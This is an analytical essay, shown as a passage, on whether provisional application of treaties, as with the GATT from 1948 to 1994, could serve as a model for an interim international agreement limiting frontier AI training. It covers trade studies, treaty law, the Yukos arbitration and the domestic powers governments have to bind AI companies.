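The increase in trade was 41 per cent between two formal members and 56 per cent between two participants that were not members, but the difference was not statistically reliable. Formal membership therefore brought no measurable extra trade to a country that was already applying the rules.

In *The WTO Promotes Trade, Strongly But Unevenly*, Subramanian and Wei estimated that the GATT and WTO had raised world imports by about 120 per cent, or $8 trillion in 2000. They looked at each country's imports from each trading partner separately, and controlled for everything that changed within each importing and exporting country from year to year. Rich countries accounted for most of the increase, because they had cut their average tariffs from over 15 per cent in 1947 to about 4.5 per cent. Developing members had made binding promises on less than a third of their tariff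 lines before the last GATT round. Trade did not grow in sectors that governments had left out, such as farming and clothing.

Roy (2011), in *Is the WTO mystery really solved?*, objected that earlier studies had either left out pairs of countries with no trade between them or failed to control properly for each country's trade barriers with the rest of the world. When he corrected both problems, the effect on trade disappeared for formal members in every decade. It remained only for the broader group of participants, and only between 1950 and 1960.

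Larch, Monteiro and colleagues (2019), in *On the Effects of GATT/WTO Membership on Trade*, reached the opposite conclusion by adding sales within each country to the data. They reasoned that lower barriers lead firms to sell abroad what they used to sell at home, and that a study using only international trade data misses this shift. They found that membership raised trade between members by 171 per cent and trade between members and outsiders by 88 per cent. When they left out domestic sales, their estimate turned slightly negative.

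| Study | Period | Main change in method | Trade between two participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rose | 1948–1999 | Standard gravity model, formal members | About zero |
| Goldstein and colleagues | 1946–2004 | Counts colonies and other participants | 43% higher |
| Roy | 1950–2000 | Includes pairs that did not trade | No gain, except for participants in 1950–1960 |
| Larch and colleagues | 1980–2016 | Includes sales within each country | 171% higher |

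The estimates range from nothing to 171 per cent, too widely to support a single figure for the whole period. They agree more about the early years of provisional application. Rose's own results for single years imply that two members traded about 80 per cent more than two outsiders in 1950 and 90 per cent more in 1955. Goldstein and colleagues put the effect at 136 per cent before the second round of tariff talks ended in 1949, and at 93 per cent in the early 1950s. Roy's one positive result is also for the 1950s. Some of this may reflect Europe's recovery from the war, which the models capture only roughly, but the early GATT does seem to have increased trade.

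None of these studies can compare provisional with definitive application, because no government ever applied the GATT definitively. The closest available comparison is between the GATT and the WTO, which replaced it in 1995. Rose thought the WTO might do better than a "provisional GATT" that left old national laws in place. Larch and colleagues found that the GATT increased trade between members more than the WTO did, while the WTO had the larger effect on trade with non-members. According to their summary of Subramanian and Wei's results, developing countries that joined after 1995 increased their trade by 32 per cent, while those already in the GATT had gained nothing. But the later group had to make much larger tariff commitments to join, so definitive status may not have caused the gain.

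### The costs of provisional status

The best-known critic was John Jackson, an American trade lawyer who in 1990 proposed the kind of organisation that became the WTO. He said the GATT had "birth defects", including its provisional status, the protection of old laws and the lack of a proper organisation.

The protection of old laws was a drawback, and its burden was uneven, as Wyndham White and the European Community had complained. Governments did not have to disclose protected laws, so an exporter might learn of one only during a dispute. Defenders can answer that the clause made a quick start possible, and that the rulings confined it to a shrinking group of mandatory laws. Bringing the GATT into force would not necessarily have removed those laws, because the 1955 reservation would have allowed governments to keep them. The WTO agreement ended the exemption, except for a special provision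 that let the United States continue to bar foreign-built ships from its domestic trade.

The GATT's institutional weakness came mainly from the failure of the Havana Charter, rather than from provisional application. The GATT's text did not create an organisation, so its entry into force would not have created one either. In practice the GATT did have a secretariat, a council and panels, although it had no formal constitution as an organisation. *In the Club* (Santoro 2007) therefore goes too far in stating that no international organisation dealt with trade issues between countries until the end of 1994.

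Dispute settlement also had gaps. The contracting parties adopted panel reports by consensus, and some were never adopted. The 1979 codes each had their own members and procedure, which fragmented the system. In his foreword to the WTO's history of GATT disputes, Roberto Azevêdo, then the WTO's director-general, nevertheless credits "pragmatic experimentation" with turning two short articles into a working body of procedure. He was not a neutral judge, but the cases that Hudec and colleagues studied give his view some support. In 63 of them, the contracting parties or a code's members ruled after a panel had reported, and they upheld the panel in 58.

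Provisional status may also have reduced trade by leaving exporters unsure whether the terms would last. The clearest evidence that such uncertainty matters comes from China. The United States gave China most-favoured-nation tariffs in the 1980s but had to renew them every year. When China joined the WTO in 2001, American tariffs barely changed, but the low rates became permanent. Larch and colleagues cite an estimate that the greater certainty alone explains 22 per cent of the subsequent growth in Chinese exports to the United States. Exporters under the GATT faced a milder version of this risk, because any government could leave on sixty days' notice. Provisional application probably added little to the risk they would have faced under a treaty in force, however, since WTO members can also leave, on six months' notice, and no government left the GATT after 1953.

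## Is a provisionally applied treaty legally binding?

A provisionally applied treaty is legally binding between the governments that have agreed to apply it. A government that breaks it commits an international wrong, as it would under a treaty in force, unless the governments concerned have agreed on something weaker. Lawyers have argued more about how closely provisional application resembles entry into force, and about whether the GATT itself or the Protocol bound governments after 1948, than about whether such a treaty is binding.

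### The rule in the Vienna Convention

The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties is the main code on how states make and end treaties. Under Article 25(1), states can agree to apply all or part of a treaty provisionally, either through a clause in the treaty or "in some other manner". The GATT's drafters began with the first method but settled on the second.

Under paragraph 2, provisional application ends for a state when it notifies the others that it does not intend to become a party to the treaty, unless the states have agreed otherwise. The state need not give reasons or advance notice. The GATT governments had agreed on different terms in the Protocol, which required sixty days' notice and let a government stop applying the GATT without ruling out accepting it later.

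The United States signed the Vienna Convention in 1970 but has never ratified it, so Article 25 does not bind it as a treaty rule. It can still have a duty to apply a treaty provisionally, because that duty comes from a state's own agreement to do so. The United States had been applying the GATT on that basis for two decades before the Convention existed.

Article 25 leaves much open, including the legal effect of provisional application and the consequences of a breach. The International Law Commission, a group of 34 lawyers elected by the UN General Assembly to clarify and develop international law, tried to fill these gaps. Its work ended with the *Guide to Provisional Application of Treaties, with commentaries thereto* (2021), which contains twelve short guidelines and an explanation of each.

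The Guide is not binding. The Commission described it as generally reflecting existing law, with some parts closer to recommendations. On 9 December 2021 the UN General Assembly, in *Provisional application of treaties* (2021), welcomed the end of the Commission's work, annexed the guidelines to its resolution, and took note of the Guide and of the views governments had expressed in its legal committee. Taking note of a text does not mean endorsing it, so the Guide's authority depends mostly on how well it describes what states do.

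States often use provisional application. Of 59 treaties concluded through ECOWAS, the West African regional organisation, 48 provided for it. The European Union and Britain provisionally applied their post-Brexit trade agreement for the first four months of 2021. But the International Law Commission noted that the vast majority of provisionally applied treaties are bilateral. States have less experience with provisional application among large groups, as in the GATT.

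### How states can agree, and what they then owe

Under guideline 4 of the International Law Commission's *Guide to Provisional Application of Treaties* (2021, version without commentary), states can agree to provisional application through a separate treaty, a decision of an international organisation or conference, or a declaration by one state that the others accept. The Guide's annex collects clauses from real agreements. One comes from a 2002 protocol on a Caribbean climate centre, whose founding agreement needed seven ratifications to enter into force. The signatories used the protocol to apply the agreement among themselves in the meantime, much as the GATT governments had done in 1947. Members of the UN's tourism organisation passed a resolution to apply an amendment to its statutes provisionally.

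A declaration by a single state is the least certain method. In 2013 Syria declared that it would apply the Chemical Weapons Convention provisionally, although the Convention has no clause on the subject. The head of the organisation that administers the Convention treated the declaration as a request and had it sent to the member states, none of which objected. The Commission cited this as an example, but its rule is stricter because it requires the other states to accept the declaration expressly.

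States that took no part in negotiating a treaty can also agree to apply it provisionally. Article 25 mentions only "negotiating States", but the Commission dropped that limit because other states had also come to apply treaties provisionally. It pointed to commodity agreements that never entered into force and that governments kept extending provisionally. Guatemala, Mexico, Nigeria and Poland joined one of these, the 1994 tropical timber agreement, while it was being extended.

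Under the Commission's Guideline 6, states that agree to apply a treaty provisionally, in whole or in part, take on a "legally binding obligation" to do so and must carry it out in good faith. The Commission made this a presumption because agreements on provisional application often don't state their legal effect. Negotiators who want a trial period without legal force therefore have to say so in the text.

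The obligation starts on the date and under the conditions the states have chosen. It binds only the states that have agreed to it and does not change the rights or duties of others. A state cannot use its domestic law to excuse a breach, although the agreement itself can allow for domestic law, as the Protocol did.

The Commission was much more cautious about reservations, which are statements a state makes to exclude or change the effect of particular provisions on itself. It found too little practice to set out detailed rules, and guideline 7 leaves the matter open. In principle, a state may be able to attach a reservation to its provisional application of a treaty.

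The GATT provides some of the missing practice. According to the United Nations printing of the treaty, India signed the Protocol in June 1948 but delayed its tariff cuts on six groups of products, including canned pineapples, tobacco and cars, until February 1949. Ceylon signed on the condition that it could renegotiate some duties it had recently raised. India and Pakistan also refused to apply the agreement to South Africa, as one of the GATT's articles allowed. These statements let governments join before they had settled every difficulty. The product exceptions had ended by the end of 1949.

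### Breach and exit

Guideline 8 follows from the obligation in guideline 6. Since a provisionally applied treaty binds, breaking it is an internationally wrongful act. Under the general law of state responsibility, the state that broke it must stop the breach and repair the damage, and the other states can respond, within limits, in ways that would otherwise be illegal.

Provisional application usually ends when the treaty enters into force between the states concerned (Guideline 9). A state can also end it under Article 25 by announcing that it will not become a party. The Commission accepted that other grounds exist, since a state might, for example, want to stop applying a treaty for now but still plan to ratify it.

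The Commission considered a default notice period but decided against one, partly to keep provisional application flexible. If a treaty doesn't set a notice period, a state may therefore be able to end provisional application as soon as the others receive its notification. Many negotiators prefer to specify when notice takes effect. Under the 2010 trade agreement between the European Union and South Korea, for instance, it took effect on the first day of the following month.

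Rights, obligations and legal situations that arose during provisional application survive a state's departure, unless the states have agreed otherwise. A government that broke the rules in March and left in April would still be responsible for the breach.

### Is it the same as entry into force?

The Commission's 1966 draft of what became the Vienna Convention referred to treaties entering into force provisionally. The states that negotiated the final text changed this to provisional application, but many people kept using the old phrase. In 2021 the Commission complained that this had caused confusion about the legal effect of provisional application.

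Some governments objected to provisional application itself. Colombia attached a reservation to Article 25 when it ratified the Vienna Convention, because its constitution gives Congress the power to approve treaties and does not recognise provisional application. Others accepted the practice but disliked how the Commission described it in its 2018 draft guidelines, which referred to an obligation to apply the treaty as if it were in force. Critics thought this wording blurred the difference between a temporary arrangement and full consent to a treaty.

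The International Law Commission kept the binding obligation in its final version but removed the comparison, explaining that it wanted to avoid "equating provisional application with entry into force". The Commission wrote that provisional application is not subject to every rule of treaty law, and that it is neither a substitute for entry into force nor a way around domestic procedures.

This was a sensible compromise, but it left some uncertainty because the Commission did not list the rules that do not apply. The clearest differences in its commentary concern how a state can leave. If a treaty in force has no withdrawal clause, Article 56 of the Vienna Convention allows withdrawal only in some cases and requires twelve months' notice. The Commission chose not to extend that notice period to provisional application, and the Convention's formal procedure for terminating a treaty in force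 does not generally apply either. But while provisional application lasts, a state must carry out the provisions it has agreed to apply, just as if the treaty were in force.

The GATT fits this account of the law better than the Commission's advice. Its members had binding duties and could leave more easily, as one would expect from the guidelines. But for 48 years they also used provisional application as a substitute for entry into force, which the Commission warned against.

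### One breach under four kinds of commitment

Suppose five states agree that no AI developer on their territory may start a training run above a certain size until inspectors from the other four have visited. One of them then secretly lets a company start such a run without the inspections. Whether that state has broken international law depends on the kind of commitment it made.

| Commitment | Has the state broken a legal duty? | How can it leave? |
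|---|---|---|
| Political declaration | No | At any time |
| Signed but unratified treaty | Only if the run defeats the treaty's object and purpose | By making clear that it will not become a party |
| Provisionally applied treaty | Yes | By notifying the others, at once unless the agreement sets a notice period |
| Treaty in force | Yes | Under the treaty's withdrawal clause, or under Article 56 if it has none |

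If the agreement is only a political declaration, the state has broken its word without breaking the law. The other four can criticise it, stop sharing research with it or abandon the declaration. They can also stop selling it computer chips if no treaty obliges them to sell. Lawyers call such unfriendly but lawful steps retorsion. The four cannot justify breaking another treaty with that state, because it has done nothing illegal.

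Article 18 of the Vienna Convention requires a state that has signed a treaty but not ratified it to refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose. This obligation is much weaker than a duty to carry out the treaty. Skipping one inspection would probably not breach Article 18, since inspections could still begin once the treaty was in force. The case for a breach would be much stronger if the treaty's purpose was to prevent anyone from building a certain kind of system and the state built one in a secret training run.

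A state that breaks Article 18 commits a wrongful act, so the others can demand that it stop and can take countermeasures. Countermeasures are acts that would normally be illegal, such as suspending a duty under another agreement, taken to bring the wrongdoer back into compliance. They must be proportionate and cannot involve force. In practice, the four would have to show that the run had defeated the purpose of the treaty, and the state could dispute this for a long time. It could also end its Article 18 duty by announcing that it would not ratify.

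If the treaty is provisionally applied, the state cannot make that argument. It had a duty to allow the inspection and did not, so the breach is clear once the facts are known. The other states can demand that it stop the breach and can take countermeasures. The Commission also thought that, after a material breach, a state could suspend provisional application towards the offending state alone and resume it once that state had remedied the breach.

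GATT governments had a remedy of this kind. In 1952 they authorised the Netherlands to limit imports of American wheat flour because the United States was restricting dairy imports in breach of the agreement. The remedy suits a tariff agreement because a government can raise a barrier against one country's goods without raising it against others.

A limit on AI development is harder to suspend towards only one state. If one of the four responded to a breach by letting its own developers exceed the limit, the resulting models would affect the three compliant states as much as the offender. The other three could still refuse the offender's inspectors or withhold information from it. If those steps were too weak, a state's main remaining option under the treaty would be to stop applying it altogether, which provisional application makes quick.

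If the treaty were in force, the state would have broken the same duty, and countermeasures would again be available. The Vienna Convention also has fuller rules for treaties in force on when the other parties may respond by suspending or terminating the treaty. Under Article 60, they can do either by unanimous agreement after a material breach, which includes violating a provision essential to the treaty's purpose. A party that the breach specially affects can suspend the treaty between itself and the offender.

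Article 60 also covers treaties under which one party's breach radically changes every party's position. Disarmament treaties are the usual example, and a treaty limiting AI could well qualify. After such a breach, any innocent party may suspend its own performance towards all the others. The Commission's Guide has no equivalent provision, though its reference to other grounds for ending provisional application leaves room for one. Parties to a treaty in force must normally give three months' notice before acting under Article 60, except in cases of special urgency.

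The four states that kept their commitments gain most of the legal benefit when the treaty moves from signature to provisional application. Entry into force adds clearer rules on collective responses and makes it harder to withdraw quickly. This could matter a good deal for AI, because a state that wanted to start a forbidden training run could first withdraw from a provisionally applied treaty. If the agreement set no notice period, the other states might have no time to react.

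### Did the Protocol enter into force in the GATT's place?

Someone who doubts the GATT precedent could accept all this and still object that the Protocol did take effect in 1948. On this view, the GATT never bound governments on its own. They applied it because the Protocol, a separate and shorter treaty, required them to, so the GATT does not show that a treaty can bind states without entering into force.

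A lot of evidence supports this reading. The Protocol had its own condition, the eight signatures, which Australia and France completed in New York on 13 November 1947, two days before the deadline. The 1989 panel on Norwegian apples and pears, which the WTO quotes in its guide, referred to "the entry into force of the Protocol". The contracting parties' other agreements also entered into force in the ordinary way. Chile's special protocol entered into force in September 1948, and a set of amendments followed in October 1957, even though the agreement they amended was still not in force.

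US lawyers and officials described the GATT's legal status similarly. Kolligs (1990) wrote in *The United States Law of Countervailing Duties and Federal Agency Procurement* that the GATT had become "legally binding" under the Protocol. A document printed for the US Senate Finance Committee noted that Congress had never received the GATT for approval and that the United States observed it through the Protocol, which was "still in effect".

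The best evidence that the Protocol was binding comes from the negotiations. According to the record in the WTO's guide, J.M. Leddy, an American delegate, told the other delegates in 1947 that signature of the Protocol "commits the signatory Government" and was "on a par with" accepting the GATT. He concluded that all the other signatories would have to agree to any reservation a government made when signing. That conclusion makes sense only if signature created obligations, although Leddy was discussing reservations and his remark does not settle every question about the Protocol.

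The way the GATT ended also suggests that the duty to apply it came from the Protocol and the later accession protocols. The contracting parties' decision of December 1994 terminated those protocols rather than the GATT itself. Once the protocols ended, nobody had a duty to apply the GATT.

The 1989 panel's phrase is weaker evidence than it looks, because the panel mentioned the Protocol's entry into force only in passing. The Protocol had no article on entry into force, just a condition and a starting date. But the other evidence is strong enough without the panel, and the objection is largely right.

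The GATT was binding because governments had agreed to apply it through the Protocol of Provisional Application, and this is not unusual. The International Law Commission traced the legal effect of provisional application in general to the states' agreement to apply the treaty. Where that agreement is a clause in the treaty itself, the clause has to take effect before the rest of the treaty. The Commission also accepted that a state's obligations might come from the treaty or from a separate agreement, and did not think the difference changed what the state had to do. GATT panels likewise ruled on whether governments had followed the GATT's articles, although the Protocol made those articles binding.

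The negotiators of 1947 were able to set easier terms by writing a second agreement. It required eight signatures instead of the 85 per cent condition, and its exemption for old laws and shorter notice period made signing less risky. An interim AI treaty could use the same method, with a short agreement that takes effect quickly and a longer one that takes effect later.

But the short agreement would still have to take effect. The Protocol required all eight named governments to sign by 15 November 1947. If France had refused, none of the other seven would have had to apply the GATT on 1 January. The negotiators could have named only those seven, and the Protocol would then have bound them and left France free to set its tariffs as it liked.

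## Can a government commit before its legislature approves, and how would the rules reach AI companies?

Russia signed the Energy Charter Treaty, which protects trade and foreign investment in energy, on 17 December 1994 and applied it provisionally from then on. The government sent the treaty to parliament in 1996, but parliament never ratified it. In 2014 arbitrators in The Hague nevertheless ordered Russia to pay about $50 billion for breaking the treaty, in a case brought by former shareholders of the oil company Yukos. The case is the most expensive test so far of whether a government can commit its country before the legislature agrees.

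Yukos had been Russia's largest oil producer. According to OSW's *Final verdict in the ‘Yukos case’* (2025), the Kremlin drove it into bankruptcy between 2003 and 2006 by imposing multi-billion-dollar fines for alleged tax arrears. On 18 July 2014, the arbitrators found that this was an unlawful expropriation. They put the shareholders' loss at $66.7 billion and deducted a quarter because the shareholders were partly to blame. The three awards totalled $50.02 billion: $39.97 billion for Hulley Enterprises, $8.20 billion for Veteran Petroleum and $1.85 billion for Yukos Universal. By October 2025, interest had raised the amount due to more than $65 billion.

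### The limit in Article 45

Article 45 of the treaty required each signatory to apply it provisionally, but only as far as this was "not inconsistent with its constitution, laws or regulations". A signatory could also declare, when it signed, that it could not accept provisional application. Russia made no such declaration, so its defence depended on the exception for conflicts with domestic law.

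The shareholders and Russia read that limit differently. The shareholders' "all or nothing" reading asked only whether a state's law allowed it to apply treaties provisionally. Russian law did, so under that reading Russia had to apply the whole treaty, including Article 26, which lets investors take a state to arbitration. Under Russia's "piecemeal" reading, a state had to apply an article provisionally only if that article was consistent with its law. Russia argued that Article 26 was not, because Russian law did not let arbitrators decide disputes over taxation and other acts of public authority.

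The arbitrators chose the first reading on 30 November 2009. They thought a state should not be able to limit an international obligation by citing its own laws unless the treaty clearly allowed it. On 20 April 2016, the Hague District Court adopted the piecemeal view and set the awards aside.

The Hague Court of Appeal reinstated the awards on 18 February 2020, adopting a reading between the two. It held that domestic law could exclude part of the treaty only if it barred provisional application of that article or type of article. An ordinary conflict between an article and a statute was not enough. The court found no such bar in Russian law, and added that Article 26 did not conflict with Russian law anyway.

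The Dutch Supreme Court upheld this interpretation on 5 November 2021. It sent back one question, whether the shareholders had committed fraud during the arbitration. TASS, the Russian state news agency, reported that the rulings on the Energy Charter Treaty had become final. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal rejected the fraud argument on 20 February 2024. On 17 October 2025 the Supreme Court dismissed Russia's last appeal and called the dismissal "a definitive end" to the dispute, according to AP (2025).

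The shareholders still have to collect the money, and are seeking to enforce the awards in England. In *Hulley v Russia* (2026), the Commercial Court rejected Russia's objections on 2 March 2026, except on about $50 million in costs, according to the law firm BCLP's *Latest Development in the USD 50 Billion Yukos Saga* (2026).

Leaving the treaty did not help Russia. The breach was already several years old when Russia gave notice in August 2009 that it would not become a party. Its provisional application ended sixty days later, but Article 45 protected existing investments for a further twenty years.

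A serious constitutional argument supported the piecemeal reading. If an executive can accept every article by signing, it can expose the country to enormous liabilities under rules that parliament never approved. Russia's Constitutional Court held in December 2020 that the government had lacked the power to accept the arbitration clause without ratification. But the other signatories had no practical way to check each article against the laws of dozens of countries, and Russia could have declined provisional application when it signed. The Dutch courts' reading seems fairer to the other signatories, though it doesn't bind courts or tribunals elsewhere.

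### When domestic law is an excuse

The International Law Commission's general rules also favour the treaty partners. Under guideline 10, a state cannot use its domestic law to excuse a breach. Under guideline 11, a state whose government had no authority to agree can escape the commitment only if the violation of its law was "manifest", meaning obvious to any other state acting normally and in good faith, and concerned a rule of fundamental importance.

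That test is hard to meet. In 2002 the International Court of Justice rejected Nigeria's argument that a 1975 boundary declaration was invalid because Nigeria's military council had never ratified it. The court held that states need not follow constitutional developments in neighbouring countries, and that a limit on a head of state's authority is not manifest unless it has at least been properly publicised.

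States can protect their legislatures in advance by writing limits from domestic law into the agreement, a right that Guideline 12 preserves. The Commission gives Article 45 as an example, along with trade agreements of the European Free Trade Association (EFTA), under which a state may apply the agreement provisionally "if its constitutional requirements permit". The EFTA wording is safer for an AI treaty because each government checks its own law before it starts applying the treaty. Under Article 45, Russia's partners learned of the supposed conflict with Russian law only after the breach.

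A president could bind the United States to an AI agreement internationally and still lack the power to make American companies follow it. The Truman administration avoided this problem in 1947 because Congress had already delegated the necessary powers to the president.

### The United States: authority in advance

Truman's government accepted the GATT as an executive agreement, relying on the Reciprocal Trade Agreements Act of 1934. That Act let the president conclude tariff agreements and change the tariff by proclamation. When Congress renewed it in 1945, it allowed cuts of up to half the duties then in force. On 16 December 1947 Truman proclaimed the new American rates, and they took effect on 1 January without another vote in Congress.

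The Act was a weaker basis for the GATT's general rules on trade. The existing legislation clause helped, because the president had not promised to override any statute. But when Congress extended the Act in 1951, it added that the extension implied neither approval nor disapproval of the GATT. It repeated the disclaimer in later extensions, and again in 1974, when it first authorised regular payments towards the GATT's expenses. The 1951 extension also provided that no trade agreement could prevent certain restrictions on farm imports, and in 1955 the United States had to ask its GATT partners for a waiver. Congress approved the trade rules as a whole only in December 1994, when it accepted the WTO agreement.

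Presidents now conclude most American international agreements without the Senate's two-thirds vote. These agreements rest on a statute, an earlier treaty or the president's constitutional powers alone. The State Department's list of considerations for choosing an agreement's form includes whether it needs new legislation, how much risk it creates for the whole country and how urgent it is. Since September 2023, the department has had to report new binding agreements and important non-binding ones to Congress every month, and to publish most of them.

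A US president can provisionally apply a treaty that the Senate has not approved. The United States and Cuba have applied a maritime boundary treaty this way since 1978, renewing the arrangement by exchanges of notes. But respecting a maritime boundary requires little from private companies.

An AI treaty would require a good deal more than the GATT did. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the Supreme Court held that the president could not turn an international obligation into domestic law when neither the treaty nor Congress had done so. An executive agreement capping the size of training runs would therefore not in itself make larger runs illegal in the United States. If the cap covered military systems, it would also conflict with the Arms Control and Disarmament Act, which forbids any commitment to limit American armaments "in a militarily significant manner" without a treaty or further legislation.

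Executive agreements are also easy to leave. Barack Obama joined the Paris climate agreement in 2016 without a Senate vote, and Donald Trump has since withdrawn from it twice. Other AI powers would have to consider whether a commitment made on one president's authority would last after that president left office.

### The European Union, China and Australia

Article 218(5) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union expressly allows the Council, where the member governments sit, to authorise provisional application when it authorises signature. The European Parliament must consent before the Union concludes most major agreements, but it has no formal vote at this earlier stage. The Council and Commission have often waited for Parliament's consent anyway before provisionally applying important trade agreements. However, the post-Brexit agreement with Britain had applied provisionally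 for almost four months before Parliament consented.

The Union can apply only the parts of a treaty that fall within its own powers. It provisionally applied most of its trade agreement with Canada from September 2017, pending ratification by member states, but left out some parts, including the investment court. Germany's Constitutional Court had allowed this in October 2016, on condition that Germany could end provisional application. An AI treaty would probably divide similarly. The Union already regulates commercial AI models, but national security remains the responsibility of each member state, so rules on military or intelligence systems would need the member states' consent.

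China's Law on the Procedure of the Conclusion of Treaties, adopted in 1990, has no article on provisional application. Under the law, the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress decides whether to ratify treaties and important agreements, including political treaties and any agreement that conflicts with Chinese law. The State Council, China's cabinet, approves many others. A serious limit on frontier AI would most likely go to the Standing Committee. Ratification need not take long, since the committee normally meets every two months and does not oppose the leadership. The leadership makes the real decision, and a partner would learn little from the formal procedure about whether it wants the agreement.

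Australia would have more difficulty committing before its legislature approves. It was one of the eight governments whose signatures started the GATT, but when it signed the Energy Charter Treaty in 1994, it declared that it could not accept provisional application. Since 1996, Australian governments have normally laid a treaty before Parliament for 15 or 20 sitting days before taking binding action, so that a committee can examine it. They also generally wait to ratify until Parliament has passed any legislation the treaty needs. A government that agreed to provisional application at signature would be acting before the committee's review. The procedure has an exception for urgent treaties, but even if a government used it, AI companies would have no duty under Australian law until Parliament created one.

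### From a state's duty to a company's

An AI developer cannot be a party to a treaty between states. If a treaty bans starting a large training run without an inspection and a developer does so, the developer's conduct does not automatically count as the state's. The state is in breach if it did not do what the treaty required, for example because it failed to pass or enforce a law against such runs.

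Governments can pass a treaty duty on to AI companies in several ways. A statute can ban a training run and punish whoever starts it. A licensing system makes permission a condition of training or releasing a model, so a regulator can adjust the terms without new legislation. Export controls restrict what a developer may send abroad or share with foreigners. A contract can attach conditions to public money or computing power, but it binds only companies that accept it.

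Inspection usually needs a statute, because a treaty gives foreign inspectors no right under domestic law to enter private premises. The United States ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention in April 1997, but Congress did not pass the law on inspecting private plants until October 1998. Inspections of American industry began in 2000, although the treaty was in force throughout those three years. A government that applied an AI treaty provisionally could also be bound to allow inspections before it could legally give inspectors access, unless it had the necessary powers before it signed.

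AI laws elsewhere were not written for this purpose. The EU's AI Act lets the Commission order a developer to restrict or withdraw a model it has placed on the European market, and China requires security assessments for many public chatbots. Both systems are aimed mainly at products offered to the public, so limiting the training of a model that its developer kept for internal use would require further legal authority.

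### What a US president can require now

Official American policy is voluntary. An executive order of June 2026 asks developers of the most capable models to give the government access for up to 30 days before they release a model to other trusted partners. Its Federal Register text states that nothing in the relevant section authorises mandatory licensing. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* also describes the order as stopping short of formal licensing.

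The administration showed that it could restrict an AI company without a licensing law. On 12 June 2026, ten days after the order, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence before giving any foreign person access to its Mythos and Fable models. This applied even to Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The company could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models for everyone within hours (Rozenshtein, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, 2026). The department lifted the requirement on 30 June, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

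The department had used an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement on one company immediately, without public consultation. A senior official later told Congress that the move had neither undergone nor needed interagency review, according to S&P Global (2026). Such a letter is the fastest tool available to a government that has to carry out a treaty quickly.

The order's legal basis is less secure. Rozenshtein, a law professor, thought it plausible, at least for the model's weights, the numbers that make up the model. But someone who uses a model over the internet never receives the weights. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the department's own rules treat cloud computing as a service outside export control, and that the department said in 2016 that potential access to a technology does not amount to releasing it. The department might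 reply that users can copy a model's abilities by training another model on its answers. The essay argues that this reply is unconvincing because the rules also exempt compiled software, even though skilled users can reverse-engineer it. A lawsuit filed on 23 June made similar arguments against the order.

Even if the courts accepted the broadest version of this power, it would not obviously cover the main duty in an interim AI treaty. When an American company trains a model in an American data centre with American staff, it exports nothing. The president could make the training run less profitable by restricting foreign access to the finished model, or harder to staff by restricting foreign employees, but neither step would forbid the run.

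The Defense Production Act of 1950 comes closer, because it lets the president give orders to private industry for national defence. President Biden used the Act's information-gathering powers to make AI companies report on their training and safety tests, in an order that Trump later rescinded. A president could use the same powers to carry out a treaty that required only reporting. Compulsory testing would be harder to justify. Ball and Frazier (2026), in *Kicking the Tires*, argued that the Act does not clearly allow the government to make a company hand over a model, and proposed a voluntary testing period instead.

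The Act also lets the president allocate materials, services and facilities as he thinks necessary for national defence. A government could try to use this power to keep computing capacity away from large training runs. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, described the power as very broad as written but barely used since the Korean War. He was writing about a Pentagon threat to make Anthropic drop restrictions on military use, which is nearly the opposite of imposing a safety limit. He noted that the Supreme Court is sceptical when the executive claims vast powers from unclear statutes, and had recently struck down most of Trump's emergency tariffs on that ground. Congress had extended the Act only through September 2026, so later use would require another renewal.

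Emergency economic powers look even weaker. Ball and Frazier doubted that courts would let a president use them to impose a review system on American companies. The Harvard essay notes that the relevant statute exempts "informational materials", which might include a model's answers.

The strongest evidence for presidential control comes from practice. On 26 June, two weeks after the order to Anthropic, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to selected partners at the government's request. The wider launch had to wait for the administration's approval, which Axios reported on 8 July. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* concludes that the framework is voluntary "in name only". The think tank is a critic of the administration, but the events it describes support the view that companies will comply with requests if they fear something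 worse.

Pressure of this kind would be a poor way to carry out a treaty. It has influenced when companies release models, but there is much less evidence that it could stop them from training new ones. The framework is also secret, so other governments could not check what it required of American developers. And a company that resisted could challenge the legal basis of the request in court. *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, by the legal research group LawAI, had concluded that a robust system for tracking and licensing frontier models would almost certainly need new legislation. In 2026, existing powers turned out to reach further than many people expected, but that conclusion still largely holds for limits on training.

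### The bills before Congress

Three bills from late 2026 would fill part of the gap. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 4 December 2026) compares them. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

| Bill | Who would test models | Main requirement | Limits on development |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Models must meet government safety standards | Regulator could cap the growth of capabilities or inputs |
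| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | Government approval before release | No comparable cap reported |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent organisations | No binding federal safety standards | No comparable cap reported |

The SAFE AI Act would matter most for an interim AI treaty because it would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal testing body, require companies to set and follow limits on "inputs to the development of frontier models". Computing power is the obvious input, so the United States could impose an agreed international cap on companies without passing another law. The Center could also require specified levels of human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues think would allow it to ban fully automated AI research. Government evaluators would already be working inside the companies, although foreign inspectors would presumably need separate permission.

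The MONITOR Act would give the government's present practice of approving releases a legal basis. But a release licence comes after training, too late to enforce a cap on the training run itself. The FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive of the three. As Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) described it in July, the original version concentrated on transparency, independent audits and reports of serious incidents. These measures would help a government know what its developers were doing, which it would need to know under any treaty.

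Most of the SAFE AI Act, the strongest bill, would take effect only after 18 months, though the Commerce Secretary would almost immediately gain emergency powers to halt a model. The first governments began to apply the GATT two months after they settled its text. If the United States joined an AI treaty on a similar schedule soon after passing the Act, it would have to rely on emergency orders for more than a year.

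None of the bills has become law, and the SAFE AI Act has one Republican supporter. This Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so the sponsors will have to reintroduce the bills in the next one, where the Democrats will have the majority. As of September, President Trump still opposed federal legislation, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

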